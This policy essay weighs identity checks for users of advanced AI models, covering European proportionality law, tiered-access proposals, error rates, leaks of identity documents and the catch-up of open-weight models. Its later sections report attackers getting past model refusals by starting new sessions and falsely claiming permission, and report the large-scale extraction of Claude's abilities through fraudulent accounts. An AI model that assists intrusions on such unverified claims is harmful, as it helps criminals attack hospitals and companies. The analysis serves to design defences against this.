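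European case law suggests that the fewer people a check affects without a reason specific to them, the longer it can reasonably last. In the airline passenger case, the CJEU allowed states to check all flights within the EU only while they faced a current terrorist threat, but let them keep checking selected routes, subject to regular review. The ruling does not bind companies, but the link it draws between breadth and duration is a useful guide.

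Trusted Access does well by that reasoning because the danger is tied to hacking capabilities, the models that require the check are listed, and people who refuse it can still use a useful model. An expiry date could even be harmful. If the scheme lapsed, OpenAI would have to either open GPT-6 Cyber to everyone or close it to the defenders it had approved.

An identity check that starts with a narrow scope will not necessarily keep it. OpenAI's organisation check began with advanced models and by August 2026 could also apply to products, features and programmes. Buying advertisements required business verification too, though not a personal document. Verifying advertisers may be sensible, but it is unrelated to preventing cyberattacks. Anthropic's phrase "other safety and compliance measures" could cover almost anything. Without an expiry date, a check can expand gradually without anyone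 having to justify it.

Regular review would deal with most of this. For each capability, the developer could ask whether the danger is still serious and whether people can now get the same help elsewhere without identifying themselves. GPT-5.5-Cyber would be a good candidate for review, because OpenAI still restricts it to customers it has already approved, although newer and more capable cyber models exist. OpenAI will shut down the API version on 1 February 2027 rather than open it to more people.

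The organisation check needs an expiry date or a review more than Trusted Access does, because a developer who wanted an image generator had given no sign of being dangerous, and how advanced a model was had only a loose link to how dangerous it was. Anthropic's checks are harder to judge while Anthropic has not published what triggers them. A check prompted by suspicious behaviour can reasonably remain available for as long as such behaviour exists, but a routine check of ordinary accounts is closer to a blanket measure.

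### The case for permanent tiers

Supporters of permanent checks would argue that the checks should not expire because the risk is lasting. Banks keep verifying new customers even when they have recently found little money laundering, because people will keep trying to do it. Dangerous AI capabilities also persist, and each new generation of models may add to them. OpenAI made a similar argument in April when it wrote that safeguards "cannot wait for a single future threshold" and must grow along with capability. It also used the banks' term for identity checks, "know your customer".

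*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published in 2023 by the research group GovAI, proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to verify their customers. The companies would also keep records, report high-risk customers and be able to suspend access at any time. The scheme would use a threshold of computing power, adjusted as technology changed, to cover developers of the most powerful models and exempt most other customers. Because the proposal concerned the few organisations able to build a frontier model, it lends little support to checking the millions of people who use one.

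*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) extends permanent checks to users. Its first tier consists of deliberately limited systems for learning, which anyone may use anonymously. The second is for research and development and requires registration and identity checks, which become stricter as capability rises. The third, for frontier systems, is open only to vetted organisations and purposes, and every use is recorded. Regulators or an independent standards body would assign the tiers. Toh and Jain accept that developers can act faster, but nobody independent verifies developers' decisions.

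They rate a system from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the seriousness of the field in which people use it (D), and its purpose and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A modest program that manages part of a power grid would therefore be in tier 3 because of D alone. The breadth of access, X, runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the system anonymously), and must not exceed a limit B:

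X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

B falls or stays level as capability, autonomy or seriousness increases, and rises or stays level as demonstrated safety improves. In another version of the formula, B is the widest access that keeps expected harm below a level the regulator has chosen to tolerate. Widening access weakens the operator's control and so raises expected harm, which means the regulator has to stop widening it at some point. The formula shows whether access should widen or narrow but not where to draw the lines, because no one can yet measure expected harm that precisely. Toh and Jain themselves call the science of evaluation young.

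The formula for the permanent tier leaves out time by design, so access changes when the evidence about a system changes. This is better than an arbitrary ninety-day limit, provided somebody regularly looks for new evidence. But the proposal leaves it unclear how an old model would move to a lower tier. If tier 3 means "at or near the frontier", last year's model drops out once better ones appear. If it means a fixed level of danger, the model stays, and more ordinary systems join it as they improve. Anonymous users' tools would then fall further behind every year.

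The tiers also apply to whole systems. GPT-6 Astra would probably belong in tier 3, so a student could not simply use it for help with an essay, although OpenAI now lets ordinary customers do so with filters. Toh and Jain would answer that a student does not need the most capable model to learn. That may be true of many students, but it is a surprising reason to restrict harmless use when a developer can restrict the hacking capability separately. They admit that their scheme concentrates powerful tools among fewer people, and that some developers will publish model weights regardless.

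The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists restricting API access to vetted users as one example of a way to reduce serious risks. It describes vetting as a way to stage a release, with access widening as monitoring produces evidence. The code therefore supports vetting users first and widening access gradually, but it doesn't require this, and it gives no particular support to keeping a tier closed permanently. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices align with the code.

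The comparison with banking is strongest on how long identity checks should last. It would also support broader checks than either company wants, because banks identify every account holder, however small the balance. An AI developer may learn about its users' fears, which are more private than the spending a bank sees, so a permanent rule for AI users would need tighter limits on records than one for bank accounts.

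### Privacy and anonymity

The developer who complained about organisation verification feared that OpenAI could keep a government document indefinitely and retrieve it at will. The companies reply that a specialist firm handles the documents and that they ask only for what they need. Anthropic adds that it does not copy the images to its own systems. This arrangement leaves fewer places from which a document can leak. It does less to keep users' names separate from their conversations, because the AI company must know which account has passed the check.

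OpenAI also wants to see more of the conversation when users do advanced security work. It warned in April that its permissive models might not be available with "zero data retention", a setting that stops it from storing a customer's requests and answers. This is understandable, because a company that relaxes its filters for a verified user needs another way to notice abuse. The exchange seems fair for a few thousand volunteers who want powerful hacking tools, but extending it to everyone would raise the same concern as *Tele2*.

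Another fear is that documents will reach the police or intelligence services. DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies* reports that security researchers found code that appeared to send data from Persona to a US Treasury bureau that investigates financial crime. This allegation is about what the code could do, and does not establish that any AI user's passport was sent to the bureau. Anthropic states that it shares identity data outside its fraud-prevention arrangements only when a valid legal process requires it. Users therefore depend on the law governing such requests as well as on the company, whose terms of service cannot change that law.

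The researchers who made the allegation publish under the names vmfunc, MDL and Dziurwa. Security researchers often work under pseudonyms, sometimes because they expose criminals and sometimes because companies threaten to sue them. To join Daybreak as individuals, they would have to show their documents to the firm they had just investigated. OpenAI could reply that they can stay anonymous to everyone but OpenAI, and that they can use its standard models without joining Daybreak. That answer is good enough for most people, but a choice of verifier would be better for someone with a specific reason to distrust the firm that checks the documents, and OpenAI would keep most of the accountability it wants.

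## How well screening works and what it costs

Screening users before they get access can reduce misuse by keeping dangerous people out, discouraging them from trying, or helping investigators find them afterwards. Whether screening is suitable depends on how well it does any of these things.

### Exclusion, deterrence and tracing

Exclusion works best when a developer already knows whom to refuse. If it has banned someone and allows only one account per person, that person can't register again with just a new email address. But a first-time attacker with a genuine passport will pass an identity check, so only vetting could keep that person out.

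Deterrence depends on whether attackers believe that their name will lead police to them. Deterrence is fairly plausible in the hospital example, where the model could help an untrained person who might be easier to frighten than a professional criminal. Less misuse on one service would not prove that the danger had fallen, because attackers may have moved to another, just as some of the violence in Amsterdam may have moved out of the search zones.

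Tracing attackers requires long-term records, since an attack may be discovered months after the attacker used the model. ID.me, an American identity-checking company, announced in May 2026 that it would by default keep biometric data for up to 12 months after a user closes an account. According to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers press five identity verification firms on data retention*, ID.me argued that this would help it detect organised groups that repeatedly open digital wallets with stolen identities. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the data, but it implies that people with stolen identities sometimes pass the initial check.

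A developer could measure the combined effect by introducing a check for some accounts first and comparing misuse on those accounts with misuse on the rest, much as researchers compared Maryland counties with and without sobriety checkpoints. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a company can run identity checks, but their instructions for these checks include no figure for the misuse prevented.

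Banks monitor customers' payments for years after checking their identity, so when a bank catches a money launderer, the identity check may have contributed little. At least 27 US states have passed laws requiring online age checks for adult content, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026). The number of laws shows that the idea is popular with legislators, but it doesn't measure how well the checks protect children. To measure that, researchers would also have to count children's visits to sites that don't check ages.

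Even if age checks worked very well, we would learn little about whether screening prevents AI misuse, because a passport shows its holder's age but not their intentions.

### What the fraudulent accounts show

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of improving their own models by extracting Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

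Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell it. These services spread requests across large networks of accounts, some on other firms' cloud platforms, and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

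This is good evidence that banning accounts one at a time does not stop a well-funded organisation. It is much weaker evidence about identity checks, because Anthropic does not report whether any of the accounts had passed one. The resellers may have defeated such checks, avoided them or never faced them. Anthropic introduced document and selfie checks for Claude two months later, so its February figures can't measure how well those checks work. The disclosure is also one company's account of its competitors, and Anthropic used it to argue for export controls.

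An identity check would probably hinder this kind of operation more than it would a single attacker. If each verified account cost a dishonest buyer $50 (an invented price), a network of 20,000 accounts would cost $1 million, while someone who wanted help with one attack on a hospital would pay $50.

The disclosure also shows that a developer can sometimes trace accounts without checking identity documents. Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. A lone attacker who sends a few dozen requests leaves far less evidence, so a verified name might help more in that case, if the name is really the attacker's.

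Anthropic responded by building tools to detect coordinated accounts and tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most. It did not extend verification to every user at that point, and it gave no results for the tighter checks.

### Why the same error rate does more harm in a larger group

In an illustrative case, a developer has 10 million users, 100 of whom are malicious. Its check stops 60% of the malicious users and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. In a second case, the developer checks only the 20,000 people who use one dangerous capability, including all 100 malicious users, with the same accuracy.

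| | Check on all users | Check on one capability |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Malicious users stopped | 60 | 60 |
| Malicious users missed | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless users wrongly blocked | 99,999 | 199 |
| Malicious share of those blocked | 0.06% | 23% |

Both checks stop the same 60 people. The universal check wrongly blocks about 1,667 harmless users for each malicious user it stops, and the narrow one blocks about three. The difference comes entirely from how rare malicious users are in each group. If *p* is the malicious share of the people checked, *s* the share of malicious users stopped and *f* the share of harmless users wrongly blocked, then the malicious share of everyone blocked is

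*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is one in 100,000, most of the people blocked are harmless even if *f* is small. The universal check would need an error rate of about one in 50,000, instead of one in 100, to block no more harmless users than the narrow check does.

Human review can correct some of the errors, as it does for airline passengers in the EU. But the universal check produces about 100,000 cases to review. At ten minutes each, 100 full-time reviewers would need about four weeks to finish them, nearly a third of a ninety-day measure. The assumed 60% is also high for a check that only establishes identity.

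The narrow check depends on the filters around the dangerous capability. If half of the malicious users get past the filters and never face the check, it stops 30 people instead of 60. The universal check would stop 30 more, but it would wrongly block almost 100,000 more harmless users, or about 3,300 for each additional malicious user stopped.

Some people would accept wrongly blocking legitimate users if each attacker could shut down a hospital. A wrongly blocked user may lose only a day's access, and a quick appeal can reduce the harm further. The argument for screening is weaker if the block lasts for months or if the developer could fix the gap in its filters instead.

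Screening also takes time from people who pass. A three-minute check takes 10 million users a total of 500,000 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for 20,000 users. Some users will need much longer because they have bad connections or broken cameras.

### Leaks of identity documents

In late August 2026 a service called Nexus began selling scans of North American identity documents on the dark web. It claimed to have more than 153 million driving licences, over 10 million identity cards and at least 579,000 medical cards. Brian Krebs, who runs the security news site KrebsOnSecurity, found his own licence offered as a free sample. *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026) describes how he searched for the licences of friends and relatives, with their permission. All nine people whose licences he found had travelled on or close to the date on the scan, and several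 had rented a car from Hertz.

The trail led to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks documents for car rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. It later admitted that an intruder had access to part of its cloud storage from April to early September. The number of victims is still uncertain, but the company gave the Illinois authorities a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*).

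Some people appear in several scans, so the count of licences will be higher than the count of people. But both figures can be right only if each affected person appears in at least ten scans on average, which seems like a lot. The sellers had a reason to exaggerate, although a search of the whole site returned roughly as many results as they claimed. IDScan did not explain how it reached its own estimate, and it had not seen all of the stolen data.

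The scans Krebs traced came from in-person checks, not from an AI company, but the case shows the risk of storing scans, since a company can't leak one it has already deleted. Krebs's scan was made in June 2025, when he rented the car. If IDScan's dates for the intrusion are right, the company still had it at least nine months later. IDScan keeps every record by default, and customers on its cheapest plan can't change that setting. There is no public evidence that its pricing contributed to the breach.

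On 23 November six members of Congress wrote to IDScan and four other identity-checking companies asking what data they keep. One was Persona, which checks identity documents for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The letter is not evidence that Persona has lost data, but the company's privacy policy allows it to keep scans of documents and selfies for up to three years after a person's last contact with it, depending on what the customer requires. Intellicheck, another of the five, deletes face scans within about a week, according to Biometric Update.

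A ninety-day check could therefore leave millions of passport scans in storage for three years. An expiry date on the check doesn't prevent this unless the law also sets a deadline for deleting the data. American law often lacks such a deadline. Illinois, for example, makes cannabis shops scan every customer's ID but doesn't limit how long they may keep the image. Craig Allen Keefner, an analyst who tracks the industry, told KrebsOnSecurity that legislators have focused on requiring verification, not on limiting the data it leaves behind. Ten of the 26 vendors his group reviewed published nothing about how long they keep ID images.

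Deletion also has drawbacks. If a developer keeps no names, nobody can use the check to trace an attacker, and without some record of documents or faces, the developer can't recognise a banned user who comes back. It could delete the images but keep a name and document number, which would preserve much of the benefit, though that smaller record would still need protection.

A leak can cause harm long after the check ends. Criminals can use a stolen licence to apply for credit, and people in hiding can't easily change their faces. The stolen images of Krebs's licence included infrared and ultraviolet scans, which document readers use to spot forgeries. Experts warned him that such images could help forgers produce licences that pass automated checks, which would make later checks less reliable.

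### People whom the check turns away

Software that compares a selfie with a passport photograph can accept the wrong person or reject the right one. A developer that demands a closer match will let in fewer impostors but reject more genuine users. Accuracy can vary with a user's age, sex and skin colour, and with camera quality, so the error rate may be high for some people even when the average is low.

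Suppose a check on five million users wrongly rejects 0.5% of a group of 4.5 million and 4% of the remaining 500,000 (these rates are again invented). It wrongly rejects 22,500 people in the large group and 20,000 in the small one. The average error rate is only 0.85%, but the small group, one-tenth of the users, suffers nearly half of the errors. A government that ordered such a check should therefore ask for error rates by group, measured on ordinary phones in ordinary light. People who are wrongly rejected may also fail on other services that use the same software, in which case trying elsewhere won't help them.

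Other people never reach the photograph step. A refugee may have none of the documents Anthropic accepts, and a pensioner who no longer drives or travels may have let hers expire. Others have valid documents but don't want to give them to a company, which is understandable after the IDScan breach.

Ivan Kopylov estimates that fewer than 5% of Russian Claude users passed when asked for identification. This is weak evidence of how many would fail in a country where Anthropic offers the service, because his figure covers people whom Anthropic's regional rules were meant to exclude, and perhaps others who decided not to try.

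A check can also put off ordinary users more than determined attackers. Someone who wants help with a letter about housing benefit may give up when a website asks for a passport, while an attacker with a plan has a reason to keep trying. The burden is greater than the number of failed checks suggests, because a developer may not record people who leave without starting the check. The developer could lose fewer of these users by accepting more kinds of proof, or by letting people without documents use everything except the dangerous capability. OpenAI takes the second approach for most security work.

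### When a similar model is free to download

Screening the users of one developer's model doesn't stop people from using an equally capable model that anyone can download. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor people who run the model on their own computers, and those people can often remove its safeguards. The benefit of screening therefore depends on how far these open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

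Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models on average since January. The estimate is for general capability, which Epoch measures with an index that combines many tests. The average gap on the index was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The hospital example depends on hacking ability, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own comparison of that ability in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released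 four months before GLM-5.2. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and they lack the active defenders that a real attacker might face. AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the results don't predict how soon open models will match the large jump it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

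Later and independent evidence suggests that open models do lag behind closed ones at hacking, but by a fairly short time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. That is compatible with AISI's result, since a few months can make a large difference when the best models are improving quickly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, but that private tests may exaggerate it if hosting companies run the open models badly. If public tests understate the gap, screening would gain more time than those tests suggest.

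How much time screening gains also depends on when it starts. If open models catch up six months after a closed model's release, a 90-day check that starts on release day ends before an equal open model appears. If testers discover the danger five months after release and the check starts then, only its first 30 days come before the open model arrives. For the other 60 days, the developer would still be checking users' identities, but an attacker could download a similar model without an identity check.

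Even then, some attackers would not switch to an open model, because running a large one takes equipment or technical skill. An untrained person might also find a familiar chatbot much easier to use, so screening would keep some of its value. Price is unlikely to stop attackers from switching. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models.

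Open models also reduce the burden of a check, because harmless users who fail it can use one of them instead. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But for a hospital's security team, a less capable model is a poor replacement if the hospital's attackers have a better one.

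The government can't extend the check to open-weight models once they are published, because nobody controls access to the copies. It can try to influence developers before they publish, but The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews did not yet cover open-weight models. For models already public, faster repairs are more useful than screening.

Even publishing security fixes carries some risk. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Ninety days of screening for a closed model would not prevent this.

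## A ninety-day identity check tested step by step

So far the hospital example has involved a laboratory finding and a check on all five million users. A narrower check backed by better evidence has a more realistic chance of passing the European test. Suppose criminals break into three Portuguese hospitals within a month, and one hospital has to send ambulances elsewhere. The attackers used a popular model's ability to work inside a computer network, run commands and look for a way into the next machine. About 10,000 of the model's five million users want this capability, mostly because they test or repair networks for a living. The Portuguese regulator orders an identity check, and the developer applies it worldwide. For ninety days, anyone who wants the capability must first show a passport and take a live photograph. Everyone else can use the model as before.

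This case is invented, but criminals have already used AI in similar ways. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacker had used Claude in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. According to ABP Live's *Claude AI Exploited In Extortion Attacks Targeting Hospitals & Governments*, Anthropic blocked the accounts, told the police and introduced faster automated screening.

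### Legal power and proof of misuse

The regulator needs a published law that allows it to order the check. The nearest model in EU law is Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. In a crisis, the European Commission can order very large platforms or search engines to assess whether their services contribute significantly to a serious threat, and to apply "specific, effective and proportionate" measures, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The measures must also be strictly necessary and last no more than three months, according to the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

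A Portuguese regulator could not use this power itself, and the power might not cover an AI developer. The article is also vague about what the Commission can demand. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* found the measures hard to predict and noted that they may even be pre-emptive. It also suggested that the time limit was a response to criticism from civil society. A law on AI screening should name identity checks explicitly, since users could hardly foresee them from a general power to reduce risks.

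Protecting patients is a legitimate aim. It is harder to prove that this model's capability played a part in the attacks, because investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used. In early 2026 IBM investigated a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. IBM found a malicious program that a language model had probably written, but it could not determine which model, according to its report *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*. In September, criminals encrypted 37 machines belonging to a group of British schools. The security firm Bitdefender inferred from the timing of the commands that an AI agent had done part of the work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics*. Similar findings in Portugal would not justify checking one developer's customers.

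Surveys are even weaker evidence. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* describes a poll of 1,200 security and IT professionals by the security company Semperis. Even if the 84% figure is right, it is a reason to improve defences everywhere, not to restrict a particular capability.

Session records are much better evidence. In June the research group OALABS reported on an amateur hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies. Somebody had given the group his complete working folder, which held logs of more than 1,000 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*). If Portuguese police found such a folder and the developer matched it to its own records, the regulator could prove the link. Outside testers should then repeat the main steps to see whether the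 capability made the attacks possible or only saved the attackers some effort.

A state must show a threat to national security before it checks every flight within the EU, but specific indications can be enough for checks on selected routes. A check on people who use the capability involved in the attacks is closer to a check on selected routes, so the regulator might not have to show such a threat.

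### Whether the check would stop the attackers

A passport check does little against someone using another person's account. The amateur in the OALABS case used a copy of Claude Code he had stolen from a Czech developer, so an earlier identity check would have recorded the innocent developer's name. A separate criminal operation searched the internet for exposed passwords and access keys, including keys for AI services. It collected 2,975 working keys in about seven weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026). The Portuguese check would therefore need to tie the capability to something a thief cannot copy, such as the physical security key that OpenAI requires for Daybreak.

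Some attackers, though, are careless enough for an identity check to work. The same amateur had asked Claude to improve his CV, which contained his real name and education. A request for a passport might have put him off, or led him to leave a record that could help identify him.

The best evidence of suitability would come from the accounts behind the Portuguese attacks. Suppose the developer finds six. If the attackers opened five of them with false details, an identity check would have made the attacks harder. If they stole five from verified customers, the regulator should order better account security instead.

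### The check compared with four alternatives

Liu and Scheffler (2026), in *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*, compare checks by how reliably they identify the right people, how well they protect data, and how convenient they are for businesses and customers. They wrote about American age checks but suggest the same approach for other online restrictions. Under the European necessity test, the developer's convenience would matter little.

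The table applies a similar comparison to the Portuguese case. The figure of 200 flagged accounts is invented.

| Measure | People affected | Main burden | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check on the capability | 10,000 | Handing over a document and photograph | Stolen accounts |
| Safety classifier | Users whose requests look dangerous | Refusals of legitimate work | False claims of permission |
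| Closer monitoring | 10,000 | Scrutiny of their conversations | May detect an attack too late |
| Switching the capability off | 10,000 | Loss of the capability | Defenders lose it too |
| Identity check on flagged accounts | 200 | Handing over a document and photograph | New accounts with no history |

A better **safety classifier** would not inconvenience most users, but recent cases suggest that lies could often deceive it. In late June 2026, a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code while breaking into six organisations. Claude once refused to continue because it recognised a working system whose owner had not clearly given permission. The operator started a new session, claimed to have permission and got help. In the OALABS case, Claude objected nine times and Codex once, and the hacker overcame these objections with a similar claim.

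A passport would not have settled this either, because it does not show whether a hospital has hired its holder to test the network. The hospital could confirm that. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper on giving defenders better access to AI, suggests that defenders apply, and that the developer or an outside body then checks an organisation's legal status, its security practices and perhaps its staff. Vetting all 10,000 users this way would be too slow, but the contractors working for Portugal's hospitals are a much smaller group. A classifier that blocks attacks on hospitals unless the hospital has confirmed the work could be less intrusive and more useful than a passport check.

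**Closer monitoring** needs no new documents, since large providers already connect requests to customer accounts. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, while Google describes periods of 90 days for standard monitoring and 60 for certain powerful models. If a hospital discovers an intrusion after 40 days, a developer with a 30-day limit may have already deleted the evidence. Keeping logs longer would help investigators but would also leave more of everyone's conversations in storage. Monitoring can prevent harm only if the software that detects abuse can also stop a session in progress.

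**Switching the capability off** works immediately and requires no personal data, but it also deprives a hospital's security team of a tool they may be using to remove the attackers. A shutdown is therefore more reasonable for a few days than for ninety, and the developer can use those days to prepare a better measure. The developer could restore access first for hospitals whose staff it already knows.

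**Checking only flagged accounts** is the strongest alternative to the proposed check. If a user is refused and then repeats the request with a new claim of permission, the developer has a specific reason to check who that user is. The attackers can open a new account after each warning, but the developer could look for shared payment details or repeated targets across accounts.

The developer could test this alternative on its own records by applying the proposed warning signs to past sessions and counting how many of the six accounts would have been flagged before the attackers reached a hospital. If five would have been flagged, the wider check fails the necessity test and the regulator should check only flagged accounts. There is a good case for the wider check if only one would have been flagged and a better classifier would also have missed most of the six.

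I expect that result to decide the legal case, because the regulator can probably get the evidence for the other steps once it has the logs.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

The developer might be able to run the check without learning who its users are. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) explains how this works for age checks. A trusted organisation checks a person's documents once and issues a digital credential, which the person keeps on their phone. When a website requests proof of age, the phone uses the credential to create a cryptographic proof and sends the website only that proof.

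Ordinary digital credentials can still reveal too much because they contain unique technical data that someone could use to recognise the same person again (Podda, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025, *The impact of zero-knowledge proofs on data minimisation compliance*). A zero-knowledge proof solves this by showing that a statement about the credential is true without revealing the credential itself. The researchers argue that data minimisation requires such techniques, but the EU's rules for its new digital identity wallets do not make them compulsory.

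For the Portuguese check, the developer would have to decide what users must prove. Proof that someone holds a valid identity document would help exclude automated accounts, but it would not identify an attacker. To keep out a banned person, the developer would also need a pseudonym that the person cannot replace. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that the current design for EU wallets lets people delete one pseudonym and get another, and that no released wallet supports a reliable limit on this. People could also rent out their proofs. Anonymous proof would lose most of the tracing that makes a passport check useful, unless an outside body kept the names and revealed one only under a court order.

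The cryptography is fairly mature. Porcelli notes that a phone can produce a suitable proof in under a second. Google says in *An age assurance tool for Europe and beyond* that Android users can already prove they are over 18 without revealing anything else. In September 2026 the company gave its zero-knowledge software to a body under Linux Foundation Europe, which should make it easier for others to inspect and adopt (Shelat 2026, *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation*).

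The systems around the cryptography are less ready. EU member states were supposed to provide identity wallets by 24 December 2026. In October only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they could meet the deadline, according to El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026). By December a senior Latvian official thought practically no country would meet it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Porcelli adds that the reference version of the wallet does not have zero-knowledge proofs switched on.

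A foreign AI developer would also have to be registered in a member state before it could sign up to request credentials from the wallets, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties*. Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) reports that using a wallet must remain voluntary and that people who decline must not be disadvantaged. The developer would therefore also have to accept other proof.

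EFF, an American digital rights group, objects even to a well-designed system because the organisations that issue credentials could become a central point of control. It also reported that a researcher had tricked the EU's age-verification app into accepting the same proof of age repeatedly. The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, blames poor implementation for such problems and recommends independent audits. Audits could find a reusable proof, but they would not stop a government from pressuring an issuer.

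Anonymous access also does not stop a conversation from revealing who the user is. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) considers a provider that tries to match the writing style of anonymous requests to its registered users. An engineer who pastes in the names of a hospital's computers may reveal even more. For an order issued in December 2026, anonymous credentials could at best be an extra option, and the developer would still need to accept passports.

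### Weighing the burden

If the check passes the necessity test, the regulator must still compare its benefit with the burden on 10,000 people. Stopping even one attack that diverts ambulances would justify taking a few minutes of their time. But at the 1% error rate assumed earlier, the check would wrongly block about 100 legitimate users, and one of them might be trying to restore a hospital's network. Hospital staff and their contractors should therefore get provisional access while someone reviews a failed check, and the review should take no more than a day.

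The documents are the longer-lasting burden. Liu and Scheffler found that 18 of the 25 American states with active age-verification laws barred companies from keeping personal information after the check. Portugal could require the developer to delete the images as soon as each check ends, and the names and document numbers when the order ends, unless the police have obtained them for a specific investigation.

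The regulator should also publish how many people passed, failed, gave up and appealed. Without these figures, it could not know whether the burden was heavier than it expected.

### What "localised" means for a remote service

The attackers could be anywhere, even though the harm in this case is local. The amateur in the OALABS case apparently lived in Addis Ababa and ran his tools from a server he had already broken into. Checking only users connecting from the countries where his victims worked could easily have missed him.

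A check limited to Portugal would have the same flaw. It would cover the security staff who defend Portuguese hospitals, while an attacker who was, or appeared to be, in another country could continue without being checked. The victims' location is therefore a poor guide to which users to check. Limiting the check by capability fits better because it covers anyone who could use the service for this kind of attack.

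The regulator could narrow the check further by applying it only to certain targets. The attackers who hit the British schools searched for the networks of other schools, according to ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*. If Portuguese hospitals gave the developer a list of their network addresses, the developer could require identification only when someone directed the model at one of them. A company testing its own office network in Leeds would not have to identify itself. Attackers might disguise the target, and the list would need careful protection, so this option would have to go through the same test on past sessions as the warning signs.

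The Portuguese regulator can set conditions for a service offered in Portugal, but it would probably struggle to extend the check worldwide and compel it for a user in Ohio. For that user, the check would be the developer's own policy unless an American authority also ordered it. The regulator should say openly that its measure depends on voluntary cooperation abroad. If the developer refused to check users outside Portugal, a check limited to Portugal might do so little that it failed at the suitability stage.

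### How the answer changes with the facts

If the threat is only suspected, the regulator cannot justify a ninety-day check. A laboratory result, or an attack that seems to involve an unidentified model, would support closer monitoring and checks on flagged accounts. At most, it might support a wider check for a short first period.

Extending the check to the whole service would almost certainly make it fail the necessity test, because the regulator would be asking 4,990,000 more people for their documents even though they do not want the dangerous capability. If the developer argued that its filters had failed and could no longer keep ordinary users away from the capability, that would be a reason to withdraw the capability or the model briefly for repairs, since checking passports would not fix the filters.

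If an equally capable open-weight model were released on day 30, the case for continuing the check for the remaining 60 days would be weaker. The regulator would need to find out whether the attackers had the skills and equipment to switch to that model. IBM thought that a less advanced model had probably written the malicious program it found, which suggests that some criminals may not need the best model. If the hospital attackers had switched to the open model, the regulator should end the check and focus on repairing the hospitals' systems.

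Renewing the check without new evidence would turn it into the kind of routine measure that London's police operated for years. The new evidence could be recent attempts to misuse the capability, even by the same attackers as before, together with a test showing that the developer's improved safeguards still fail to stop such attempts. A lack of attacks would not be enough to justify renewal.

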